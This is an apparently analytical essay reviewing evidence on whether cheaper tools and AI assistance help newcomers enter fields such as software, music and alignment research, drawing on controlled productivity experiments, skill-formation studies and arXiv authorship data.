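Until Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, the founders of an internet company had to buy servers before they knew whether anyone wanted their product. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found that this change led venture capitalists to put small sums into more startups, supervise each one less and abandon more of them, an approach known as "spray and pray". The shift was strongest in the industries where the cost of starting a company had fallen most. An earlier draft, *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (2013), describes the founders as "young and unproven".

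Some simple arithmetic shows why a cheaper first step helps unproven people, and when it doesn't. Suppose a first test of an idea costs *c*. A company that works out will be worth *V*, but building it takes a further investment of *K*. If the test reveals whether the idea is good, the investor can walk away from the bad ones, so it pays to back any founder whose chance of success *p* satisfies

*p* × (*V* − *K*) > *c*.

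If the test reveals nothing, the investor has to pay for everything before finding out, and the condition becomes

*p* × *V* > *c* + *K*.

With *V* at $30 million and *K* at $10 million, founders need at least these chances of success to get funding:

| | First test costs $2 million | First test costs $0.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| The test reveals whether the idea is good | 10% | 2.5% |
| The test reveals nothing | 40% | 35% |

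The cheaper test lets investors fund founders with a quarter of the previous minimum chance of success if early results are informative, but makes little difference otherwise. Ewens and colleagues found a similar shift, with innovation growing disproportionately in areas where investors could learn a company's prospects quickly and cheaply. Complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less, lost share.

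As the software industry became easier to enter, its biggest private companies pulled further ahead of the rest. Kenney and Zysman (2018) describe how cloud computing, free software and online platforms multiplied the number of startups. Over the same years, the number of "unicorns", private companies valued at more than a billion dollars, grew massively. Kenney and Zysman link the unicorns to a large inflow of money from new kinds of investor, so cheap computing alone probably didn't produce them.

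The new founders also got less attention from their investors. A mentor who took on twice as many junior researchers and dropped most of them early would be following the same strategy, which can be a good way to find talent but trains people badly.

### Music, books and unpredictable quality

Record labels used to decide which musicians got to record an album and sell it widely. Digital recording and online distribution let musicians do much of the recording and selling themselves, and the number of new music products tripled between 2000 and 2008. The usual view of such growth is that the extra products form a "long tail", each of which pleases a few people and adds little overall. Aguiar and Waldfogel, in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, argue that this view assumes labels already knew which music people would like.

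Suppose 300 acts want to release an album, ten of them would have a hit, and labels can afford to release only 100 albums. Labels can't predict hits perfectly, so say they find six and turn down the other four. Once recording is cheap enough for every act to release an album, listeners gain those four hits, an increase of two-thirds, although the average album gets worse and the share that become hits falls from 6% to 3.3%. If labels could predict perfectly, their 100 albums would already include all ten hits, and the other 200 would add only a long tail of less popular albums.

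The benefit of lower entry costs in music depends on how badly record labels predict which releases will succeed. In an early version of their paper, Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that tripling the number of products had benefited consumers more than fifteen times as much as the usual calculation implies. The 2016 version gives the figure as "perhaps" more than ten times, and the published abstract describes the benefit only as substantially larger. The direction of the result looks solid, but its size looks less certain.

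Waldfogel's *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products* found that music sales became less concentrated in the top albums as distribution became cheaper. Independent labels, whose artists might not have reached the market before, also produced a growing share of successful albums. One might have expected the stars to benefit most, since recorded music meets both conditions of Rosen's superstar model. Online radio and reviewers helped smaller artists by giving listeners ways to find music that traditional radio did not play.

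Another of Waldfogel's studies fits this argument less well. According to an abstract quoted in Legally Sociable's *The quality of music in a post-Napster world*, the number of new albums that passed various thresholds of quality stayed roughly constant after the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999. If three times as many releases produce many more hits, that number should have risen. It didn't, possibly because the industry's revenue collapsed over the same years, which by itself should have reduced the supply of good albums. The role of new artists in new releases did not shrink, however.

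Self-publishing gave authors a similar way around publishers. Andy Weir, for example, published *The Martian* himself in 2011, and it became a bestseller after a publisher bought the rights. Such cases show that publishers can overlook a hit, but not how often they do. They also predate generative AI, which makes it easier to write a book and not only to publish one.

The case for more attempts also applies to research, because nobody can reliably predict which project will matter. But research takes much longer to judge than music, and few people can judge it. Millions of listeners share the work of sorting songs, and each can reject a song within a minute. Suppose the 300 albums were research results that each took an expert five hours to review. The first 100 would take 500 hours and yield six good results, or about 83 hours per good result. The other 200 would take 1,000 hours and yield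 four, or 250 hours per good result.

A good automatic check would change this. If it passed every good result, rejected nine in ten of the bad ones and took no expert time, experts would spend about 30 hours per good result reviewing what remained of the extra 200. A field that cannot check work without a lot of expert time might do better to improve its checks before encouraging more people to submit.

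### When entry was broad and when rewards concentrated

The tools differed most in what they left newcomers to provide for themselves, and in how quickly other people could judge the results.

| Tool | What became cheap | What newcomers still needed | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BITNET | Exchanging messages and data | A university post and, usually, a contact | Journal reviewers |
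| Engineered mice | A research material | A laboratory and a question | Journal reviewers |
| Landsat | Data | Skill in analysing images | Journal reviewers |
| Kinect | Equipment and some expertise | Expertise in another area and a generalist partner | Journal reviewers |
| Cloud computing | Computing power | A product and some money | Investors and early customers |
| Digital music | Recording and distribution | Songs | Listeners |

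Entry was broadest when the tool supplied the one thing that people lacked. The scientists who took up Cre-lox mice already had laboratories, staff and ideas, and lacked only the licence. Universities in the bottom tier lacked much more than email, so email did little for them. A coding agent should therefore bring in people who have a good question and know how to test it but can't program. It will do less for someone who also lacks a mentor, an income and a sense of which questions matter. It will also do less for researchers who need to look inside a company's unreleased model, because it can't give them access.

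Newcomers also did well when they brought something incumbents were short of. Landsat users knew their own regions, and middle-tier engineers could analyse data that top laboratories had no time for. In alignment research, the equivalent might be knowledge of psychology, law or computer security. A newcomer whose only skill is using the same agent as everyone else has little to offer.

Being able to judge new work quickly also helped. Music releases tripled, and startups multiplied in areas where early results were informative. The changes in science were smaller, such as a 30% rise in the use of mice that had been made more accessible. Reviewing doesn't explain the whole difference, because biologists, unlike musicians, also need laboratories. But journals could not have handled three times as many papers as easily as listeners handled three times as many albums.

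Rewards went to people at the top when success depended on something the tool had not made easier to get. After BITNET arrived, the life scientists who moved into better journals were those at the top 25 institutions, perhaps because they already had the best data and colleagues. Software companies could rent computing power cheaply, but growing quickly still took a lot of money, and the companies that could raise it became unicorns. Music had no comparable barrier once streaming and downloads made it cheap to reach a large audience, which may be why its sales became less concentrated.

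### How far the analogy goes

Each of these tools supplied one input to work that people still had to do, whereas AI does much of the work itself. This difference matters most for the comparison with BITNET, because middle-tier researchers joined top laboratories' projects partly by analysing the laboratories' data. A top laboratory can now give that analysis to an AI agent. AI could therefore close the route by which BITNET widened participation, even though email is still cheap.

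Well-funded incumbents can also use far more AI than newcomers can. Email was of limited extra use to a professor who already had plenty of collaborators, and a second copy of a free satellite image is useless. Cloud computing is a better guide to the effects of AI agents, since companies can rent as much of either as they can pay for. The history of cloud computing suggests that many people would enter alignment research and a few well-funded groups would still pull ahead.

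In other ways AI could open the field more than any earlier tool did, because none of those tools did much to reduce the burden of knowledge. A Cre-lox mouse, for example, didn't come with an explanation of how to design the experiment. An AI system can explain a method, suggest a comparison and point out a mistake. BITNET users needed contacts at better universities for some of that help. People without such contacts gained least from the network, so they might gain the most from AI if its advice is good enough and they can tell when it isn't.

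The effects of earlier tools grew over several years, which is a reason not to conclude too much from the first years of AI assistance. Joint papers between universities rose only slightly in the first year after both had joined BITNET, and much more in the second and third. Use of the newly opened mice was 22% higher at first and 43% higher some years later. People need time to hear about a tool, find partners and finish projects. But the mice changed little between 1999 and 2004, while AI agents may improve enough to take over a newcomer's task before the newcomer has learned to do it well.

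Unknown people could enter music and software because others could judge a song or an early product directly, without having to trust its maker's reputation. This ease of judgment is the hardest part of the analogy to carry over to alignment research. The equivalent there is a problem with a score, because a newcomer who beats the best score so far needs no famous co-author, but these are also the problems that AI agents can most easily take over.

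When a problem has no score, newcomers have to persuade a busy expert to read their work. Training programmes that want their graduates to stay in the field could look for problems where an agent cannot tell whether it has succeeded but an expert can tell in an hour. These might include checking whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended, or finding the bug behind a surprising result.

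## Controlled experiments with novices and experts using AI

Experiments can test directly whether AI makes up for what newcomers lack. Researchers give an AI tool to some people and not to others, then compare how much weaker and stronger performers gain. In most of the early experiments, the weaker performers gained more. Results are more mixed in later experiments, which used harder tasks and better tools, and some of which also tested people after they lost access to the AI.

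### Early results with chatbots and code completion

The early studies tested tools from roughly 2020 to 2024, which mostly suggested text that a person could use or ignore. These studies are out of date as measurements of what AI can do, but the common belief that AI helps novices most is still based largely on them.

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group finished 0.8 standard deviations faster, and their texts scored 0.4 standard deviations higher. The weakest writers gained the most, and ChatGPT mainly replaced participants' effort.

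Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at work*, followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company through more than three million chats. The company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies and links to technical documents during chats. Workers received it in a staggered rollout rather than a randomised trial. Leigh (2026) reports in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that productivity rose by 15% overall and by about 30% among less experienced workers. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with six months' experience and no tool.

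The support tool was trained on millions of past conversations, including those of the company's best workers, and it spread their methods to everyone else. Alignment research has no comparable archive. Even its best researchers have not solved the field's main problems, so an AI has fewer good answers to learn from.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 management consultants. According to *Who the Agent Rewards*, consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43% and those above average by 17%. If the weaker group started at 4 points and the stronger at 6, they would end at about 5.7 and 7.0, narrowing the gap from 2 points to about 1.3. On some other tasks that looked about as hard, GPT-4 made the consultants' work worse.

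Programmers showed a similar pattern. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, described in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), developers using the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster, and the less experienced gained more. The task was to write a very basic web server, and similar code probably appeared many times in AI models' training data. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports trials by Cui, Demirer and colleagues inside three companies, where developers did their normal jobs. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) puts the gain across the trials' 4,867 developers at about 26% more completed tasks, with novices again benefiting most.

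In a more recent experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people with more and less education analysed a short report containing text, a figure and a table. Half of them had an AI assistant with the report already loaded. Leigh says AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between the two education levels. One reason gaps close is that when an AI can do most of a task by itself, the scores of everyone who uses it move towards the AI's own score. Such a result shows that the user's education matters less for that task, but it may also mean that the task now needs little human input.

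### Two results that went the other way

Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and found little effect on average. Owners who had been doing well gained from the advice, while those who had been doing badly did worse with it.

The best-known contrary result concerns experts. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

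Becker and colleagues looked for causes of the slowdown in screen recordings and interviews. The slowdown was larger on tasks that the programmers already knew well. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards, many of them unwritten. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to make major changes to the code they did accept. The trial included no novices, so it can't show whether a newcomer to the same projects would have gained from using AI.

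Sixteen people is also a small sample. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, estimates what a repeat of the trial might find if its results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials. The plausible range runs from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. The reanalysis puts the probability that AI slowed such developers down on average at 66% to 79%, much less certain than the headline suggested.

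### What changed with coding agents

METR, the organisation behind that trial, began a larger one in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many programmers were using coding agents. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error include zero.

The true gains were probably larger. Besides the programmers who refused to take part, 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimates an average speedup of 6%, and 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a substantial saving. Participants presumably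 withheld the tasks on which they expected to save the most time.

By late 2026 the main question was how much AI speeds experts up, rather than whether it does. In METR's November pilot, replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with the newer Claude Fable 5 made people 1.8 times faster. Unless Opus 4.6 slowed people down, the speedup over working without AI is at least that large. But the task came with a score, which suits AI well, and the pilot did not compare novices with experts.

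Established researchers also report large gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, more than half of them researchers, academics or PhD students. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team, depending on how METR asked. Speed can rise more than value because people start doing tasks that AI makes easy, such as building an elaborate dashboard their project hardly needs. The survey had a very low response rate, and METR's own staff, who knew that programmers had badly misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains.

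METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data, staff surveys and interviews, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. This was not an experiment, but together with the pilot and the survey it makes the 2025 slowdown a poor guide to how much experts gain from AI now. It also weakens the idea that newcomers will catch up simply because experts have little to gain.

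### Work beyond people's training

The most important question for entry into alignment research is whether AI lets people do work they have no training for. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 673 final-year IT apprentices at 12 German vocational schools. Half received ChatGPT Pro, and half worked without the internet, as they would in an exam. Each apprentice did one task from the curriculum and two that software or network engineers normally do.

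AI raised scores on the two harder tasks by 26 to 31 percentage points and roughly doubled scores across all three. It also made apprentices more likely to submit an answer, especially on the tasks that those without AI found hardest. Apprentices who had used AI understood the work at least as well as the others when they answered questions about it afterwards without AI. Those who rated themselves better at using AI generally gained more from it, but earlier schooling made no clear difference. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's benefit, since the other group could not use a search engine either.

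The apprentices were still working close to their own trade. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested 573 management consultants on three data science tasks that were outside their background and that ChatGPT could not solve alone. Some of the consultants were given ChatGPT and trained to use it. They beat those without it but did not reach the level of professional data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did no better than the comparison group.

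A philosopher who runs alignment experiments with a coding agent is in much the same position. This needn't be a problem if the agent is always available and someone on the team can judge the results, but it is more of a problem for a philosopher working alone.

Coding agents can also hide how much someone understands. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a website. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had to write the code themselves, with help from a chatbot that explained syntax and gave examples of at most five lines. Students who had done better on a test of web programming produced better websites with the chatbot, but novices and experts scored about equally well with the agent.

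However, students who used the agent did much worse than those with the chatbot on questions about the code they had handed in, and weaker programmers did worst. The groups then added new features to their websites without the agent. The agent users started with better code but gained little from it because they understood it less well. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026. A better agent would presumably write better code, but that alone would not make its users understand it.

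### Whether people who use AI learn less

In the burden-of-knowledge model, AI brings people into a field if it shortens the time they need to learn it. Better work with AI doesn't show that people are learning, so researchers have to test them again without it.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. The group with AI understood less of it afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) sets this trial beside several others:

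| People | What they did, with or without AI | Later results without AI, compared with the group that never had it |
|---|---|---|
| 52 developers | Learned a programming library | 17% lower |
| 117 people | Wrote essays | No detectable difference in knowledge |
| 211 undergraduates | Studied an unfamiliar technical topic | 0.27 standard deviations higher, most of it lasting a week |
| 1,222 people, in several trials | Solved maths and reading problems | 0.42 standard deviations lower |

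Bastani and colleagues also found harm in a field experiment, cited in *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) as "Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning". High school students with an unrestricted AI tutor later did worse on maths exams without it. The customer-support workers, however, kept their gains when the tool was temporarily down, so they must have learned something from its suggestions.

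In three of the four studies in the table, people who asked AI for explanations or hints retained more of what they had learned than people who asked for finished answers. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place, so the same approach may not help newcomers as much. A low price may also encourage use that hinders learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available.

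Most of these tests lasted minutes or days. A three-month trial by the economist David Autor and researchers at Google is better evidence about careers, because it followed practising patent lawyers at different levels of seniority. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that 133 lawyers at 11 American firms took part. Independent attorneys scored their work without knowing who had used AI. Access to an AI drafting tool raised draft quality by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90.

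The lawyers also reviewed drafts without AI, to test their judgment. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that senior lawyers who had used AI for 90 days showed better judgment than seniors who had not. Junior lawyers showed no gain on average, although AI had improved their assisted work the most. Their scores spread out, with more strong and more weak results. Autor told Fortune that young professionals should "beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*).

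Only 91 of the lawyers completed every stage, so dropouts may have affected the results. The result is still worrying for alignment research, because reviewing a draft for flaws is a lot like judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and the people who improved at it were already experienced. The spread among juniors is more encouraging, because some seem to have learned a good deal. A training programme could test participants without AI every few weeks to find out which of them are learning, and change how the others work.

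### Why the results differ

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) finds that gains in programming are much smaller in realistic settings than in laboratories, and that the setting accounts for about 36% of the differences between studies. Laboratory tasks usually have clear instructions and a known right answer. The 2025 trial, by contrast, used million-line projects that AI did not know well, and some of what reviewers would want was not written down.

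Users also differ in how well they notice the AI's mistakes. Suppose AI gets a task right with probability *q*. If it gets the task wrong, the user notices with probability *d* and then does the task alone, succeeding with probability *p*. The user's overall chance of success is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *d* × *p*.

Some invented numbers show what follows:

| | Success alone | AI is right | AI's errors noticed | Success with AI | Hands in an unnoticed error |
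|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, routine task | 30% | 90% | 20% | 91% | 8% |
| Expert, routine task | 80% | 90% | 90% | 97% | 1% |
| Novice, hard task | 10% | 40% | 20% | 41% | 48% |
| Expert, hard task | 80% | 40% | 90% | 83% | 6% |
| Hurried expert, hard task | 80% | 40% | 50% | 64% | 30% |

The routine task resembles the early experiments, in which novices nearly caught up. On the hard task, the novice still gains far more than the expert, so average gains alone would make this look like another success for novices. But nearly half of the novice's results now contain an error that the novice has missed. In a research group, the mentor usually has to find those errors.

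The last row shows how AI can make an expert worse. An expert who would succeed 80% of the time alone has to notice about 83% of this AI's errors to do equally well with it. The programmers in the 2025 trial did check carefully, but this took extra time, which the formula leaves out. The Kenyan owners had a different problem, because a shopkeeper can't easily tell whether business advice is good before acting on it.

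Some direct evidence suggests that experts check AI output more than novices do. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals using AI. Experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied and pasted, delegated whole tasks and skimmed the results. The ways of working that preserved understanding also tended to leave less of the task finished, so a newcomer with a deadline has a reason to avoid them.

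A reliable score that immediately shows whether an attempt has worked removes much of the novice's disadvantage, because the novice can keep asking the AI to try again. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 92% of the time. However, an agent can do the same without the novice. The experiments give the least reason to expect novices to do well with AI alone on problems without a score.

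### Gains on a task and entry into a field

All of these studies measure people whom a researcher or employer had already chosen, mostly on tasks that came with the job or the experiment. The number of people is fixed before the experiment starts, so participation cannot rise or fall. Even *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), which randomised AI feedback across 34,340 scientific manuscripts, covered only people who had already written a paper. The German apprentices who attempted tasks they would otherwise have left blank come closest to a measure of entry, but they had been given those tasks in a classroom.

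Large gains for novices could lead to either more or fewer jobs for them. If a support centre's novices each handle 30% more chats, 77 of them can do the work of 100. The company might let the number fall to 77, or hire more novices because each now earns it more money. Leigh calls the hiring evidence mixed. American payroll data show hints of slower hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish and Australian studies find little sign that AI is responsible. GitHub records of what novice and senior programmers publish can show who contributes outside a job, though they don't isolate the effect of AI as cleanly as controlled experiments do.

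AI may also make it harder for capable newcomers to prove themselves. When novices and experts submit equally good code, as they did in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, a code sample no longer shows who is worth training. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from an open practice site, where anyone can use AI, to contests that ban it and supervise entrants in person. The records suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds screen out people who use AI instead of practising, but not those who use it alongside practice. An alignment training programme could similarly ask applicants to criticise a flawed experiment in a supervised interview. Without such a test, selectors may rely on references and well-known universities, which favour people who already have contacts.

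An experiment could measure how AI assistance affects entry to the field by randomising access before people join. A funder might take applicants whom a training programme has narrowly rejected, give a random half of them a large budget for coding agents and computing, and count how many in each half have alignment work accepted for publication within three years. The other half would have ordinary chatbots, since nobody could keep them from using AI altogether. If the budget doubled the share who succeeded from 5% to 10%, the funder would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because the field is small, recruiting that many would probably take several years, and the agents would change during that time.

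## Scientific publishing since 2022: new authors and widening gaps

Nobody has yet randomised access to AI before people enter a field, so the best evidence on entry comes from publishing records. Computer science is the most useful field because it includes much alignment research and its records cover the same people for years. Since 2021, the number of authors posting computer science papers on arXiv has nearly doubled. Incumbents have also become more productive, though by no means all of them.

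### Entrants and continuing authors

Growth in the number of authors accounted for 98.9% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv between 2022 and 2025, using a formula that divides growth between the number of people and output per person. Li and colleagues get 91.1% when they credit each paper only to its first author. On these figures, the field grew mainly because more people joined it, and higher output per person contributed little.

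Tracking individual authors gives a different result. Li and colleagues define new entrants as people who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv after 2021. Returning authors had posted before 2021 but not in that year, and continuing authors posted in both 2021 and 2025. The last three columns of this table are calculated from their counts and averages, with credit shared among co-authors.

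| | Authors in 2025 | Papers each | Total papers | Share of authors | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entrants | 203,928 | 0.328 | 66,900 | 66% | 44% |
| Returning authors | 36,574 | 0.493 | 18,000 | 12% | 12% |
| Continuing authors | 68,081 | 0.988 | 67,300 | 22% | 44% |

As groups, entrants and continuing authors each wrote about 67,000 papers, but there were three times as many entrants. Continuing authors' output rose by 41.3% from its 2021 level. Without that rise, the field would have produced about 132,500 papers in 2025 instead of 152,200. The extra papers make up about a quarter of the field's net growth since 2021, although under the formula, nearly all of that growth comes from the number of authors.

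More than half of the people who posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2021 (87,539) posted none in 2025. They had averaged 0.342 papers in 2021, almost the same as the entrants averaged in 2025, so many of the entrants may be no more attached to the field than the people they replaced. About 131,000 of the entrants posted their first paper in 2025, and it is too early to know how many will post another.

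A low average doesn't mean that entrants do poor work. Someone who shares a single paper with two co-authors scores 0.33. Of the authors who scored below 0.25 in 2025, 90% appeared on only one paper, which had at least five authors. The score doesn't show whether they did much of the work on that paper or almost none.

### Gaps between people who started level

The most productive people in any field tend to stay in it, which could make continuing authors appear to be pulling ahead. To check this, Li and colleagues ranked authors by their 2018–2020 output, divided them into 20 groups, and compared the same people in 2021 and 2025. Output became more unequal within every group.

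The gains were also far from universal. Among the top 5% of first authors, average output rose by about a third, but the median stayed at two papers a year. At the 90th percentile of that group, output rose by two-thirds. When credit is divided among co-authors, 43% of the top 5% produced less in 2025 than in 2021. AI may therefore have accelerated some incumbents, but not all of them.

Very few newcomers became top producers. In 2025, about 2,500 people, under 1% of authors, each wrote more than four papers' worth of work, and together they produced 11% of the papers. Nine in ten of them had already been publishing in 2021, though most of the group's output came from people who had written four papers or fewer that year. Incumbents with middling output could therefore join the top group within four years. However, four years is a short time to build a research group, with or without AI.

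Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps may be widening because researchers have unequal access to advanced models and computing power, and unequal skill in using them. A simpler explanation is that some researchers took on more students. A professor with ten students shares the credit for ten people's papers with or without AI, and would have in 2015 as well.

### Who comes back

Publishing once is a weak form of participation. Li and colleagues checked whether people who published their first computer science paper between 2010 and 2022 published another within three years. Their likelihood of doing so depended a good deal on whether the first paper had an established co-author, meaning someone with earlier computer science publications.

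| First paper written with | People | Published again within three years | Published in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An established co-author | 158,870 | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Other newcomers only | 15,331 | 51.5% | 27.7% |

Some of this gap must reflect who finds an established co-author. PhD students usually have their supervisor as a co-author on their first paper and several more years of funding. But an experienced co-author also passes on research taste and contacts, and probably knows what to work on next.

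Suppose, generously, that having an experienced co-author accounts for the whole gap. If AI lets 1,000 more people write a first paper without one, the field gains about 515 authors who publish again. If AI instead leads 1,000 people who would have had an experienced co-author to work without one, the field loses about 190 returning authors. The outcome depends on whether mentors keep taking on juniors when they could use agents. These cohorts provide little evidence on that, since nearly all of them entered the field before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

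### How much of the growth is due to AI

Li and colleagues did not measure AI use, and the growth in authors looks like a continuation of an older trend. Between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023, the number of authors was already growing slightly faster than the number of papers, so output per author fell. ICLR, the machine-learning conference, received 24 times as many submissions in 2025 as in 2017, from 25 times as many people. AI-related subfields accounted for about 70% of the growth in computer science papers since 2010–2012, and jobs and money in AI would have drawn people to them even without AI assistance.

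If anything changed after 2022, it was output per author. By first-author counts, it contributed about 1% of the growth up to 2021–2023 and about 9% between 2022 and 2025. The change is small, but it is what one would expect if AI mostly helped people who were already publishing.

Most of the entrants were not new to research either, since about three-quarters of those who arrived between 2010 and 2024 had published before, most often in computer science. Some had simply started posting preprints. The number of computer science papers on arXiv rose twelvefold between 2010 and 2023, while the number of formal publications in DBLP, an index of computer science journals and conferences, only doubled.

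The figures on people from other fields fit the hopeful view of AI better. Their yearly number grew about twentyfold between 2010 and 2024, compared with sevenfold for people who had already published in computer science. In 2024 there were 26,104 of them, about 40% from medicine and the life sciences and 35% from engineering. Coding agents should presumably help many of them. But this movement began long before coding agents existed, and comparing 2010 with 2024 cannot show whether it sped up after they appeared.

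### Whether AI users publish more

Researchers studying how AI use relates to output usually identify AI users from the text of their papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a detector by comparing abstracts from before 2023 with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They applied it to 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 and counted authors as AI users from the month of their first flagged abstract. Their output then rose by 36% on arXiv (excluding core AI subfields), 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% on the social science server SSRN, compared with similar unflagged authors.

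The gains were largest for people who probably find writing in English hardest. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 43% on arXiv and about 89% on each of the other two servers. Authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained 24% on arXiv and 46% on SSRN. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the pattern makes sense because the tools were then mainly good at writing.

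Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption produces a gain even when there is none. Suppose a researcher posts one paper a month on average, and a useless detector flags 20% of papers at random. The month before the first flag can't contain a flagged paper, so it tends to be a month with few papers, 0.8 on average. Later months have no such restriction, and their average is one. Output seems to jump by 25%, although the researcher's habits have not changed. If the detector flags a share *p* of papers, and monthly output varies at random around a steady average (a Poisson distribution), then

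apparent output after the flag ÷ output in the month before it = 1 / (1 − *p*).

Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the arXiv analysis, replacing the AI detector with rules unrelated to AI. The percentages here are converted from their average estimates, which are in logarithms.

| Event that counted as adopting AI | Apparent rise in output afterwards |
|---|---|
| First abstract the AI detector flagged | 43% |
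| First abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| First paper picked at random | 35% |
| First abstract the detector flagged in 2021 or early 2022, before ChatGPT | 12% |

An author's first use of the word "data" seemed to help as much as AI did. The false gain also grows with the share of papers the detector flags, so a group that uses AI for more of its writing would show a larger false gain. This may explain part of the difference between language groups. The critique has since appeared in PNAS, according to RITM, Renault's research centre.

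Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the bias exists but argue that it explains only part of the gain. When they flagged papers at random at the same rate as their detector, the rise after a detector flag was still about 13% larger than the rise after a random one, and 20% larger with a stricter detector. They also classified people by their 2023 papers, then compared the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output had risen by 17% to 25%, although this test had no comparison group. A third test compared new AI users with similar authors whom the detector had not yet flagged, including some it would flag later. The gain was about 7%, which they regard as a minimum.

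A gain of between 7% and 25% seems more believable than the original 36%. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that even this may partly reflect who chose to use AI. The estimate also mostly measures help from the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024, so it is probably a poor guide to how coding agents affect output now.

### Early-career authors and the value of good prose

A larger estimate comes from the social sciences and psychology. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026) looked for twelve words or word stems whose use had at least tripled since 2021. They counted people as AI-assisted writers if these words became more common in their titles and abstracts after 2022, and matched each of them with a similar author whose use had not risen. The AI-assisted group published 19% more peer-reviewed articles in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more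 in 2025. The average prestige of their journals rose by only about 1%. Early-career researchers and people from countries whose languages are very different from English gained more than others.

The 72% estimate may have a weakness related to the one Renault and colleagues found. Suppose 10% of abstracts contain at least one of the twelve words whether or not AI was used to write them. An author with two papers after 2022 then has a 19% chance of using one of the words, and an author with six has a 47% chance. People who publish more are therefore more likely to be classed as AI-assisted, whatever tools they use. Filimonovic and colleagues got estimates between 52% and 88% when they varied their definitions, but most of those definitions still rely on the same words.

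The study also excludes entrants, because it covers only people who published both before and after ChatGPT's release. Even its "early-career" researchers had already published by 2022. The result fits the early experiments, in which weaker writers gained most. It suggests that junior incumbents catch up with senior ones, but the study does not measure how many people join.

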